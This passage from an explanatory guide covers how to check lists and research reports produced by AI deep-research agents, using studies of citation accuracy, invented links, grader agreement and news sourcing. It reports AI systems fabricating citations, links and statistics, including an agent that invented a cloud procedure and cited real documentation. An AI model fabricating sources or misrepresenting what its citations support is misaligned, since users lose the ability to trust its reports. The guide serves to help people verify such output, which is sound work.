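A typical report named 162 different entities. Two lists of that length with an overlap of 0.12 share about 35 names, which is just over a fifth of each list rather than 12%. The overlap in citations is close to zero. A typical report cited 79 pages, and another report would cite only one or two of them.

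For most kinds of entity, new names kept appearing at much the same rate up to the tenth report. Geopolitical actors and hacker groups were the main exceptions, probably because there are relatively few well-known ones. There are far more security products and attack techniques, and the reports hardly overlapped in the ones they named.

The experiment covers one system, one prompt and one subject. The prompt was open-ended, so two reports could name different products without either being wrong. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of how many items a "find all" request would miss. Pykälä and Kaski note that different web addresses can support the same claim, and that they didn't fully check the software that extracted and matched the names.

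AI agents can also give different answers from run to run when a question has a definite answer. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had an agent built on the open model Qwen3-235B answer 20 DeepSearchQA questions ten times each. Two runs of the same question gave different answers 62 percent of the time. The team then made the model write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format. They also limited its early searches to queries that several drafts had in common. Disagreement fell to 38 percent, and the share of correct answers rose from 24 to 36 percent. These figures are a weak guide to current products because the test used so few questions and the success rate was so low.

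In this experiment, the agent's findings varied more than its citations, the opposite of what Pykälä and Kaski found. Zhai and colleagues counted individual factual statements, which are less likely to recur than the names Pykälä and Kaski counted. Zhai and colleagues also used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query, which probably kept the citations steadier.

Differences early in the search mattered most. In a related test with a smaller model, Zhai and colleagues added randomness at a single step. Two runs disagreed about 51 percent of the time when the randomness was at the first step and 32 percent when it was at the third. A different opening query can lead to different pages, and the later steps build on those pages.

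Variation between runs can be useful, because another run may find items the last one missed. Gupta and colleagues report that the Gemini agent's share of fully correct answers rose from 67.2 percent with one attempt to 74.5 percent with two and 85.7 percent with eight. If a question counted as solved when any attempt succeeded, a user would still have to work out which answer was right. Merging the lists and checking every item avoids having to choose between them.

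### A procedure for checking a list

1. Look for an official master list of candidates, such as a company register, a statistical office's table or a league's list of members. If there is one, ask the model for a verdict on every entry, including the constraint that each rejected entry fails.
2. Run the request twice in separate conversations, without showing the model the first list the second time.
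3. Merge the two lists, and combine entries that refer to the same thing under different names, such as Burma and Myanmar.
4. Verify every item on the merged list against every constraint, even if both runs returned it.
5. Estimate how many correct items are still missing.

A master list helps the most, because it turns an open-ended search into a fixed number of checks, as the World Bank's population table does for the vaccination question. The user also needs to check the list's definitions and date. For example, a register of airlines may not show which ones are low-cost, and it may not yet include an airline that started last month.

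The second run is more useful if it differs from the first. The user can switch to another model, start from a different constraint or search in another language. A second run can also be cheap. In OpenRouter's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna got 73.0 percent of 100 sampled questions right at about 10 cents per question, while Claude Opus 5 cost $3.32 per question at its best score.

Keeping only the items that both runs returned usually raises precision, but it can discard a large part of the correct answer. The shared items still need to be verified, because both runs may have read the same outdated table.

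### Estimating how many items are missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. Later they catch a second batch and see what share of it has marks. The same method, *capture-recapture*, works for two lists. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of verified items in each run and *m* is the number they share, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

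Suppose two runs return 20 and 18 verified items, with 12 in common. The second run found 12 of the first run's 20 items, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the correct items, there are 18 / 0.60 = 30 in total. The merged list has 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 items, so about four are missing. Its estimated recall is 0.87, compared with 0.67 and 0.60 for the separate runs. Keeping only the shared items would reduce recall to 0.40.

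The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A standard margin-of-error calculation gives an upper limit of about 35, so zero to nine items could be missing.

The user has to merge and verify the lists before making the estimate. If two of the 12 shared items appear under different names and the user doesn't notice, *m* falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 36. If instead each run contains four extra wrong items that the other doesn't, and the user leaves them in, the estimate becomes 24 × 22 / 12 = 44.

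A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the runs are independent, meaning that finding an item in one run doesn't make it any more likely to turn up in the other. In practice, some items are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 correct items, 20 of them easy and 20 hard, and each run has a 90 percent chance of finding an easy item and a 10 percent chance of finding a hard one. Each run then finds 20 items on average, and the runs share

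20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 16.4.

The formula gives a total of 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. The merged list would already have nearly 24 items, so it would look complete even though 16 were missing.

Shared blind spots always lower the estimate, because they increase the overlap relative to what the runs have found, and a larger overlap gives a smaller total. An item that neither run can reach, perhaps because it appears only in a scanned document or on a site that blocks agents, has no effect on the calculation. Two runs of one model with the same search engine are likely to share many blind spots. People have the same problem. Wu and colleagues warn that reviewers without specialist knowledge tend to overlook the same things, so their agreement can look like confirmation.

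The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. If it is well above the number of items found, that is a good reason to keep searching, but if it is close, either the list is complete or both runs may have searched the same places. Making the runs more consistent, as Zhai and colleagues did, doesn't help distinguish these two cases, because runs that issue the same queries will miss the same items.

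The opposite error, too high an estimate, occurs if the user gives the second run the first list and asks for anything missing, because that request reduces the overlap between the lists regardless of the total. The request is still worth making, but only after the estimate is done.

A user who already knows a few correct items can also leave them out of the request and see how many the model finds. If it finds only three out of five, the list is probably far from complete. Finding all five is less informative, because the items a user knows are often the easiest to find.

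Both tests require a fixed set of correct items. For a typical pair of Pykälä and Kaski's reports, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of about 750 entities, but an open-ended report on cybersecurity has no definite number of entities to include. A user who wants a complete list first needs to define exactly what counts as an item.

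## Checking the claims and citations in a research report

A written report is harder to check than a list because its claims are scattered through paragraphs and rest on sources the reader hasn't seen. Citations let the reader look up the claims, but they can fail in several ways, some of which the reader can notice only by opening the cited page.

### Four questions to ask

1. Does the link open?
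2. If it doesn't, did the page ever exist?
3. Does the page support the sentence?
4. Does the report make an important claim without citing anything?

A sound citation can have a dead link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2014 finding by Zittrain and colleagues that over 70 percent of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer worked. People had written those citations, and the pages had since moved or disappeared.

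A research report may cite a source that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. A report may also include an invented link, often a plausible address on a real site.

The third kind of failure is harder to notice. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* describes a report on the US Space Force's new office for the region around the Moon. One sentence in the report cited three real articles for plans to put tracking data into shared databases, but none of the articles mentions such plans.

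Another report in the same study included an unsourced claim that in 1992 Berkshire Hathaway expected to keep most of its major holdings whatever their price. One of the system's agents had linked the claim in its notes to that year's shareholder letter, but the agent that wrote the report left out the link. The claim may well be right, but the reader has to find the letter to check it.

### Dead links and invented ones

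Rao and colleagues tested the links in answers that ten AI systems had given to the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025). A program requested each address. If the site returned an error or didn't respond, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The team classed a link as dead if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as *hallucinated*, or apparently invented, if it had none. They didn't count a link as broken if the site refused access, because many publishers block automated visitors.

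The table shows five of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Not working | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rates of invented links ranged from 3 to 13 percent across the AI systems tested. About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's deep research product had once worked, which suggests that it found them in an outdated search index. None of GPT-4o's broken links had an archived copy, so the model may have made up those addresses.

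Together, the two deep research products invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the deep research links, so the combined figure mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's product invented links less often than six of the eight models with ordinary search.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered specialists' questions in 32 fields. The share of links that didn't work, whether dead or invented, ranged from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. The differences between fields were larger for individual models. Claude's rate, for example, was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in health care and medicine.

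Rao and colleagues then gave the three models a small program that they could use to test links before finishing an answer. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude. The fall for GPT-5.1 may be overstated, because a more detailed table in the same paper lists 1.8 percent of the model's final links as probably invented. The program couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of the models' final links, although 89 percent of similar links led to working sites when opened in a real browser. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that had already failed.

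All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer measurements are lower. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used chat histories that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Using a similar method, it classed about 1 to 2 percent of the cited links as invented. Tests of models released between February and May 2026 gave similar results. These were mostly ordinary chats, so deep research reports may still have a higher rate.

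The donated chats also show a weakness in the method. Among the links that ChatGPT took from its search results, 2.0 percent counted as invented, compared with 1.0 percent of the links that hadn't appeared in those results. A search engine is unlikely to return a page that never existed, so many of these links probably led to real pages that vanished before the archive copied them. The same problem would inflate the earlier rates. Rao and colleagues still regard their figures as minimums, partly because they left out links that blocked the test.

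### Whether the page supports the sentence

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports with citations on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. An AI grader then judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Six of the models are shown here.

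| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For half of these models, fewer than half of the citations passed the factual check. A reader who only clicked the links would find almost nothing wrong, because the pages open and are usually about the right subject. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 outperformed GPT-5.4.

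DeepResearch Bench gives a more favourable picture. Its citation test has a language model extract every distinct pair of a statement and a link, then judge whether the page supports the statement. Zhang and colleagues give the formulas for its two measures. If a report on task *t* contains *N*ᵤ,ₜ distinct pairs, of which *N*ₛ,ₜ are supported, and there are |*T*| tasks, then

citation accuracy = (1 / |*T*|) × Σₜ (*N*ₛ,ₜ / *N*ᵤ,ₜ)

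effective citations = (1 / |*T*|) × Σₜ *N*ₛ,ₜ.

Citation accuracy is the average share of claim-citation pairs that are supported. The test also measures the average number of supported pairs per report. Rao and colleagues reported citation accuracy of 78 to 94 percent on this test, depending on the system.

The gap between the two studies is probably partly due to their different grading rules. Onweller and colleagues fail a citation if the cited page doesn't contain the fact or the grader is unsure. They also treat a link at the end of a passage as the citation for all the uncited sentences before it, which is harsh if the link was meant only for the last one. Neither test measures how many claims are false, because a claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it.

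Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model with only two uses can cite few pages, so the figures at that limit may be based on a small number of citations. OpenRouter measured correct answers rather than supported citations, and found that more search turns led to more correct lists. Extra searching can help a model find the right answer but also give it more material to mix up when it writes a long report.

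### Claims without a citation

Checking only the links in a report misses claims that have no link. Amani and colleagues instead checked the claims against every page the model had cited or retrieved. The citation next to a claim supported it in 30 to 46 percent of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in pages the model had retrieved but never cited. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any cited or retrieved page.

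The claims without any support were also less accurate. On a five-point scale, an AI grader gave ChatGPT's unsupported claims an average of 2.84, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. Claims that came from an uncited page scored 3.33, almost as high. So when a report leaves out a source, it makes sense to ask the model for one before rejecting the claim.

### Why a large number of citations is no sign of quality

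Gemini's deep research product averaged 111 effective citations per report in *DeepResearch Bench*, far more than any other system, but its citation accuracy was well below Perplexity's. The count of effective citations leaves out the unsupported ones. For example, if 80 percent of a report's citations are supported, a report with 111 supported citations also has about 28 unsupported ones.

Other comparisons also give no reason to trust an answer more because it has more links. On the specialists' questions used by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per answer, of which 8.5 percent didn't work, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, of which 4.2 percent didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28 and had the highest failure rate, 9.4 percent. In the study by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini produced the most citations, but they supported its claims least well among the 11 models from OpenAI,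 Anthropic and Google.

These comparisons involve too few models to prove that citing more pages causes errors. A model that cites more pages may be less selective, or may have more chances to mix them up. The number of links mostly reflects how a product writes. It also affects how much checking is practical, since checking 111 links at two minutes each would take almost four hours.

### Where unsupported sentences arise

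*Who is the Agent to Blame?* traced unsupported sentences in reports from three open multi-agent systems to the agent that introduced the problem. In these systems, some agents search and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and a lead agent, or *orchestrator*, writes the report. The share of sentences needing a citation that had a supporting one, called *citation recall*, was 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

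In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes in only 31 percent of sampled sentences, compared with 71 percent for the agents that wrote the notes. Not every note reaches the report, whereas the orchestrator can lose or misplace a citation in any sentence it writes.

The study sorts the errors into four types:

- *Hallucination*: the agent's material doesn't support the sentence.
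- *Uncited input reliance*: the sentence depends on material that already lacked a source.
- *Uncited output*: the agent had a source and left it out.
- *Insufficient citations*: the sentence has a citation, but a necessary one is missing.

About 31 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were faults in the citations. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and cited a page that didn't contain it.

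The Space Force sentence shows how an early error can survive. A search tool's summary introduced the plans for shared databases, a second agent copied them into its notes with the links, and the orchestrator repeated them without changing them. In another case, an agent invented a procedure for scheduling Google's cloud software, including the commands, and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague sentence about scheduled limits, which made the invention harder to spot.

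Telling AI-Q not to use information without citations raised its citation recall from 64.5 to 69.6 percent on a larger set of tasks. The standard errors were three to four points, so the improvement could be partly due to chance. Users can easily add the same instruction to a request, but they still have to check the result.

### Scores for whole reports

A report can cite its sources correctly and still omit half of what the user needed. In *DRACO*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assessed both citation accuracy and completeness, using 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's deep research product. They started with 1,000 requests where users had shown dissatisfaction with an answer, removed personal details, and made the wording more specific and often broader in scope. The final tasks cover ten domains, including finance, medicine and shopping, and need sources from 40 countries.

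Twenty-six specialists helped to write a marking scheme, or *rubric*, for the tasks, averaging 39 criteria each. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as harmful medical advice. The score is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100 percent. A report that earns 80 of 100 points but also meets a criterion worth −25 would score 55 percent.

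| What the criteria assess | Average criteria per task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 67.9% |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | 73.1% |
| Presentation | 5.6 | 90.3% |
| Citation quality | 4.8 | 64.6% |

Perplexity's product running on Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 70.5 percent. Reports lose factual accuracy points for omitting required facts as well as for false statements, so a score of 67.9 percent doesn't mean that a third of the statements were false. Citation quality measures whether a report cites primary documents, which is separate from whether its citations support its claims. The high presentation score is a warning that a polished report may be much weaker in its facts.

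Perplexity built the test and its own product came first, so some caution is sensible. But Zhong and colleagues sent tasks back for revision if Perplexity's product scored above 90 percent on them, which worked against the product. A separate test, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar overall result. People wrote all 2,593 criteria for its 101 tasks, and the leading deep research products of 2025 met less than 68 percent of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed requirements the user had only implied and reasoned poorly about what they had found.

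### How far automated graders agree with people

Nearly all of these figures depend on a language model's judgement. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compared its automated method with human labels on 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the two matched for 76 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the method and the human labels and 0.71 between two people. The method therefore agreed with people only somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

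In a test of 30 examples, the grader used by Amani and colleagues agreed with people 93 percent of the time on whether a page supported a claim. That sample is too small to rule out a true agreement rate just below 80 percent. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their grader after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements, but do not report how often it agreed with people.

Scores for whole reports vary more. The same Perplexity reports scored 50.4, 70.5 or 75.5 percent in *DRACO*, depending on which of three models graded them. The top four systems ranked in the same order with all three, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

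People also make mistakes when they check claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from deep research reports in their own fields. The team hid test claims among them, four-fifths of which contained a deliberate error or were otherwise unsupported. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of the test claims correctly, so they must have accepted between about a quarter and a half of the faulty ones.

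The reviewers' accuracy rose to 90.9 percent over four rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents. Seeing the same claims again may also have helped. Still, the result suggests that people check claims more accurately when they have specific evidence to judge than when they have to find it all themselves.

### A procedure for a long report

1. **Rank the claims by consequence.** Mark those that would change the decision if they were wrong, whether or not they have a citation. For a family choosing a city, that might be the house prices and the rules on older cars.
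2. **Open the page behind every decisive claim.** Find the passage and compare its details with the report, as with a single answer. A page that supports the claim may itself be unreliable, which needs a separate check.
3. **Follow up broken and missing links.** Look for a dead page in the Wayback Machine or search for its title. If nothing turns up, treat the claim as uncited and find another source, or don't rely on it.
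4. **Sample the remaining claims.** Number them and let a random number generator pick about 30. Choosing the first 30, or the ones that look suspicious, gives a misleading estimate for the whole report.
5. **Trace any error.** Check every other sentence that cites the same page, because the model may have misread it more than once.

The sample should consist of claims rather than links, because a sample of links would leave out uncited claims. Huang and colleagues also prioritized important and risky claims, because a report can contain hundreds of claims and a difficult one can take hours to check.

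Asking the model for the exact passage behind each claim saves time because the user can then search the page for those words. This search is necessary because models sometimes invent quotations too. A second model can flag doubtful sentences first, but given the rates of agreement above, it shouldn't make the final decision.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a user checks 30 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

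(1 − *p*)³⁰.

If 10 percent of a report's claims are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If 9.5 percent are wrong, the chance is 5 percent. A user who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 10 percent, but can't rule out 8 or 9 percent. For a sample of *n* claims with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

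The table gives the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence.

| Claims checked | No errors found | One error found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |

The calculation assumes a very long report. In a report with exactly 100 claims, if a sample of 30 has no errors, the other 70 could still contain up to about eight. If the report has only one serious error, the sample has a 70 percent chance of missing it, so sampling can't replace checking the decisive claims first.

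The calculation also assumes that the user notices every error in the sample. If the user catches only half of them, as the specialists may have done when working alone, finding no errors in a sample of 30 rules out only error rates above about 19 percent.

In the earlier example, a report that takes six hours to write by hand left 330 minutes for checking. Checking ten decisive claims at ten minutes each and 30 sampled claims at two minutes each takes 160 minutes, well within that limit. Showing that the error rate is below 1 percent would require checking about 300 sampled claims and finding no errors, which would take ten hours, longer than writing the report by hand.

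## Judging the sources the model relied on

A claim can match its citation and still be wrong, because the cited page may be out of date, repeat another site's mistake or come from someone who wants to mislead. Users who check only whether the page supports the claim won't notice these problems.

Sometimes a page is accurate but covers something slightly different from what the question asks. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a question in Hindi about the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The BBC Hindi article behind the question gave 7 percent, but the AI used a figure of 10 to 12 percent from English maritime reports, which covered a different scope and period.

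### How a page gets into an answer

A search engine searches its index, a stored collection of pages, rather than the live web. The index may not yet include a page published this morning, or may still hold the old version of a page corrected this morning.

The page then has to rank well. In the COCOONBENCH tests, each search returned ten results, so the agent could find the eleventh page only by trying another query. A page that fits the query can rank high even if it is unreliable, and models don't necessarily correct for this. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models gave more weight to how relevant a page looked than to signs of credibility such as scientific references. Models also tended to favour claims that appeared more often, which helps any claim that many sites have copied.

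The model may also be unable to open the best page. Many publishers use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, and the BBC has threatened legal action against AI companies that copy its content without permission. Suzgun and colleagues based all their questions on BBC articles, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2 percent of its answers. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5 percent, possibly because its developer pays less attention to such restrictions. Claude still got 90.4 percent of the questions right, so other sites usually had the same facts, but its users saw second-hand pages instead of the original articles.

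Paywalls have a similar effect, since a free article that summarises a paywalled one is easier to reach. With a video, a model may have to rely on the title, a transcript or somebody else's description. Even when a page opens, the model may receive only a shortened version. In COCOONBENCH, a smaller model summarised each page and the agent received at most 10,000 characters of the summary, which could easily omit the one row that mattered in a long table.

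### What causes wrong answers about the news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots with web search over 14 days in February 2026. Every day they wrote 150 multiple-choice questions about that day's stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, GPT-5 85.0 percent and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0 percent. In a separate one-day test without answer options, average accuracy fell from about 87 to 71 percent.

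The six chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test. Three language models sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no page with enough relevant information | 38.8% |
| Used a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave the answer in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
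| Misread the right page | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

More than 70 percent of the errors arose because the model didn't have the right page, and only about 3 percent because it misread one. The exact shares are uncertain because all three graders agreed on the cause for just over half of the errors, and GPT-4o mini alone made more than two-fifths of them. An old page can also count as a "related page with different details", so outdated information probably caused more than the 1.8 percent of errors attributed to it.

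The second row matters most for checking because a real page supports the answer. A user can catch the error only by comparing the page's scope with the question's. For example, the page might give oil imports when the question asks for total imports, or count only men who play cricket when the question asks for all players.

### The language of the search

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3 percent accuracy compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages. They wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi article and used an English page instead. They cited English Wikipedia more than any other site for Hindi questions.

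Part of the gap has other explanations. BBC Hindi covers more local stories, which were harder in every language. The team also sent all its queries from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages up the results.

COCOONBENCH tests whether agents can search beyond web pages in one language when they need to. In one task, the searcher has to find a church whose only usable name is in French and a person whose only usable name is in Serbian, then work out which town they share. Zeng and colleagues worded each task in English, in Chinese and in a third language connected to one of the clues. Among the ten models, average accuracy ranged from 33.8 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 69.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

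In 37.8 percent of the wrong answers that Zeng and colleagues could classify, the agent used some of the necessary languages but not all of them. In 22.2 percent, it switched to a language that didn't help. Only 5.8 percent came from searches that stayed in the language of the question or fell back on English.

When the question was worded in the third language, agents stopped much less often before covering every language (13.5 percent of errors, compared with about 51 percent for English and Chinese), but they went into the wrong language more often (34.3 percent, compared with 14 to 17 percent). The tasks are harder than most users' questions because the team chose clues that have no usable English or Chinese names.

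If a question concerns a particular country, it makes sense to name the languages to search in, for example "Search in Hindi as well as English, and quote the original passage with a translation." Someone who doesn't read Hindi can then check the translation with a person who does, or at least with a separate translation tool.

### Conflicting and outdated results

*SealQA* tests models on questions for which a web search returns misleading results. Six researchers spent eight months writing 254 of these questions, known as Seal-Hard. The hardest 111, called Seal-0, are questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, got wrong in every one of 10 to 15 attempts. The scores therefore show how models perform when search results are poor, not how often they fail on ordinary questions.

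| Model | Seal-Hard without search | Seal-Hard with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 63.8% |

Search made two of these models worse. DeepSeek-R1 had no search tool, so Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into its prompt. Its accuracy on questions whose answers never change fell from 32.9 to 15.2 percent, which suggests that bad pages led it to wrong answers on questions it could already answer correctly. GPT-5 did much better with search, although the questions were already public when Pham and colleagues tested it. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and current models probably do better.

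OpenAI's o3, with search, correctly answered 45.9 percent of the questions whose answers had last changed before 2024, but only 14.5 percent of those whose answers had changed in 2025. When a fact changes, few pages report the new version at first, and hundreds may still give the old one.

Raising a model's reasoning effort didn't reliably help. On the 111 questions of Seal-0, o3 got 13 right at low effort, 19 at medium and 16 at high, differences small enough to be chance. Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning over bad pages can make a model rely on them more.

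Models did slightly worse when none of the results contained the right answer (30.0 percent for o3) than when right and wrong answers appeared together (34.7 percent). A user who sees that sources disagree has at least a chance of picking the right one, so it is worth asking the model to report disagreements instead of giving one answer without mentioning them.

### The broadcasters' study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study of AI answers about the news by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers.

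"News Integrity in AI Assistants" found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the assistants' answers to questions about the news. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 percent of answers), including missing sources and links that didn't support the claim. Accuracy problems came next (20 percent), then missing context (14 percent). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, while the other three assistants were all below 25 percent.

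Sourcing aside, questions about changing events were among those that caused the most trouble. Journalists found significant problems in 47 percent of the answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, but in only 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A death toll rises for days, and earlier articles stay online with their old figures.

The raters knew they were judging AI, and their employers compete with it for readers. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have added sourcing problems that ordinary users wouldn't encounter. The assistants had also improved in the BBC's part of the study, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent.

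The EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures when it called for rules on AI and news in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The test by Suzgun and colleagues is more recent, but it measured only whether a model picked the right fact, so its high scores don't show how much sourcing has improved.

### When the question contains a mistake

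Users can lead a model to the wrong evidence by getting a detail wrong in their question. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in questions based on English-language BBC stories. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, had been started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave a figure of 53 percent but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A model that searches for the number and doesn't check the name will answer 53 percent.

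The four models tested got 88 to 96 percent of the unaltered questions right. The table shows how they did on the altered ones, where they could also reply that there wasn't enough information. Guessing would have scored about 17 percent.

| Model | Right answers | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

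Noticing the mistake and answering correctly were partly separate skills. Grok often found the right facts without mentioning the error, while Claude often spotted the error and then chose a wrong option. Users can recover more easily from Claude's failure, because the warning gives them a reason to check again. The figures are rough because each model had only 100 altered questions, all in English.

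Models did far better in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The results appear in Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). The 30 questions assumed the truth of false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. All six chatbots caught the false premise in a question asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Overall, they debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left a false story unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers.

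The most likely reason for the difference is that people had already exposed many of these stories as false, whereas nobody publishes a correction of a detail that one user has misremembered. Other research that Abu-Fadel describes supports this explanation. Models rejected 93 percent of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of those that none had addressed.

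Turning an uncertain detail into its own question is therefore safer. A user who asks "Has the Heritage Foundation published an estimate of how much of Project 2025 is complete? If not, who has?" instead of "What is the Heritage Foundation's estimate?" gives the model a way to reject the premise that the foundation published one.

### Planted pages

Some publishers want AI models to repeat false or one-sided claims. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that chatbots were using a sanctioned Russian propaganda outlet as a source. Two months later, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) covered similar findings by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. Neither case proves that the outlets wrote their pages for AI models, but chatbots can repeat an outlet's claims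 even if the outlet wasn't targeting them.

A model is most likely to rely on a false page when few reliable ones cover the same subject, because the false page may then be the closest match to the query. A company can take advantage of the same shortage by publishing a list of the "ten best" products in a small market and putting its own first.

A model may also attribute a story to a well-known publisher that never ran it. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, but the claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. The user can check by looking for the story on the publisher's own site.

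### Do search engine users meet better sources?

Search engines also return poor pages, and they did worse than the chatbots in NPR's test. In 18 of 120 searches (15 percent), the first page of results offered only false information about the story, while the chatbots failed about 7 percent of the time. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because NPR judged the chatbots on what they wrote and the search engines on what they linked to. Google also objected that the queries were rare.

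The AI summaries above the links failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed.

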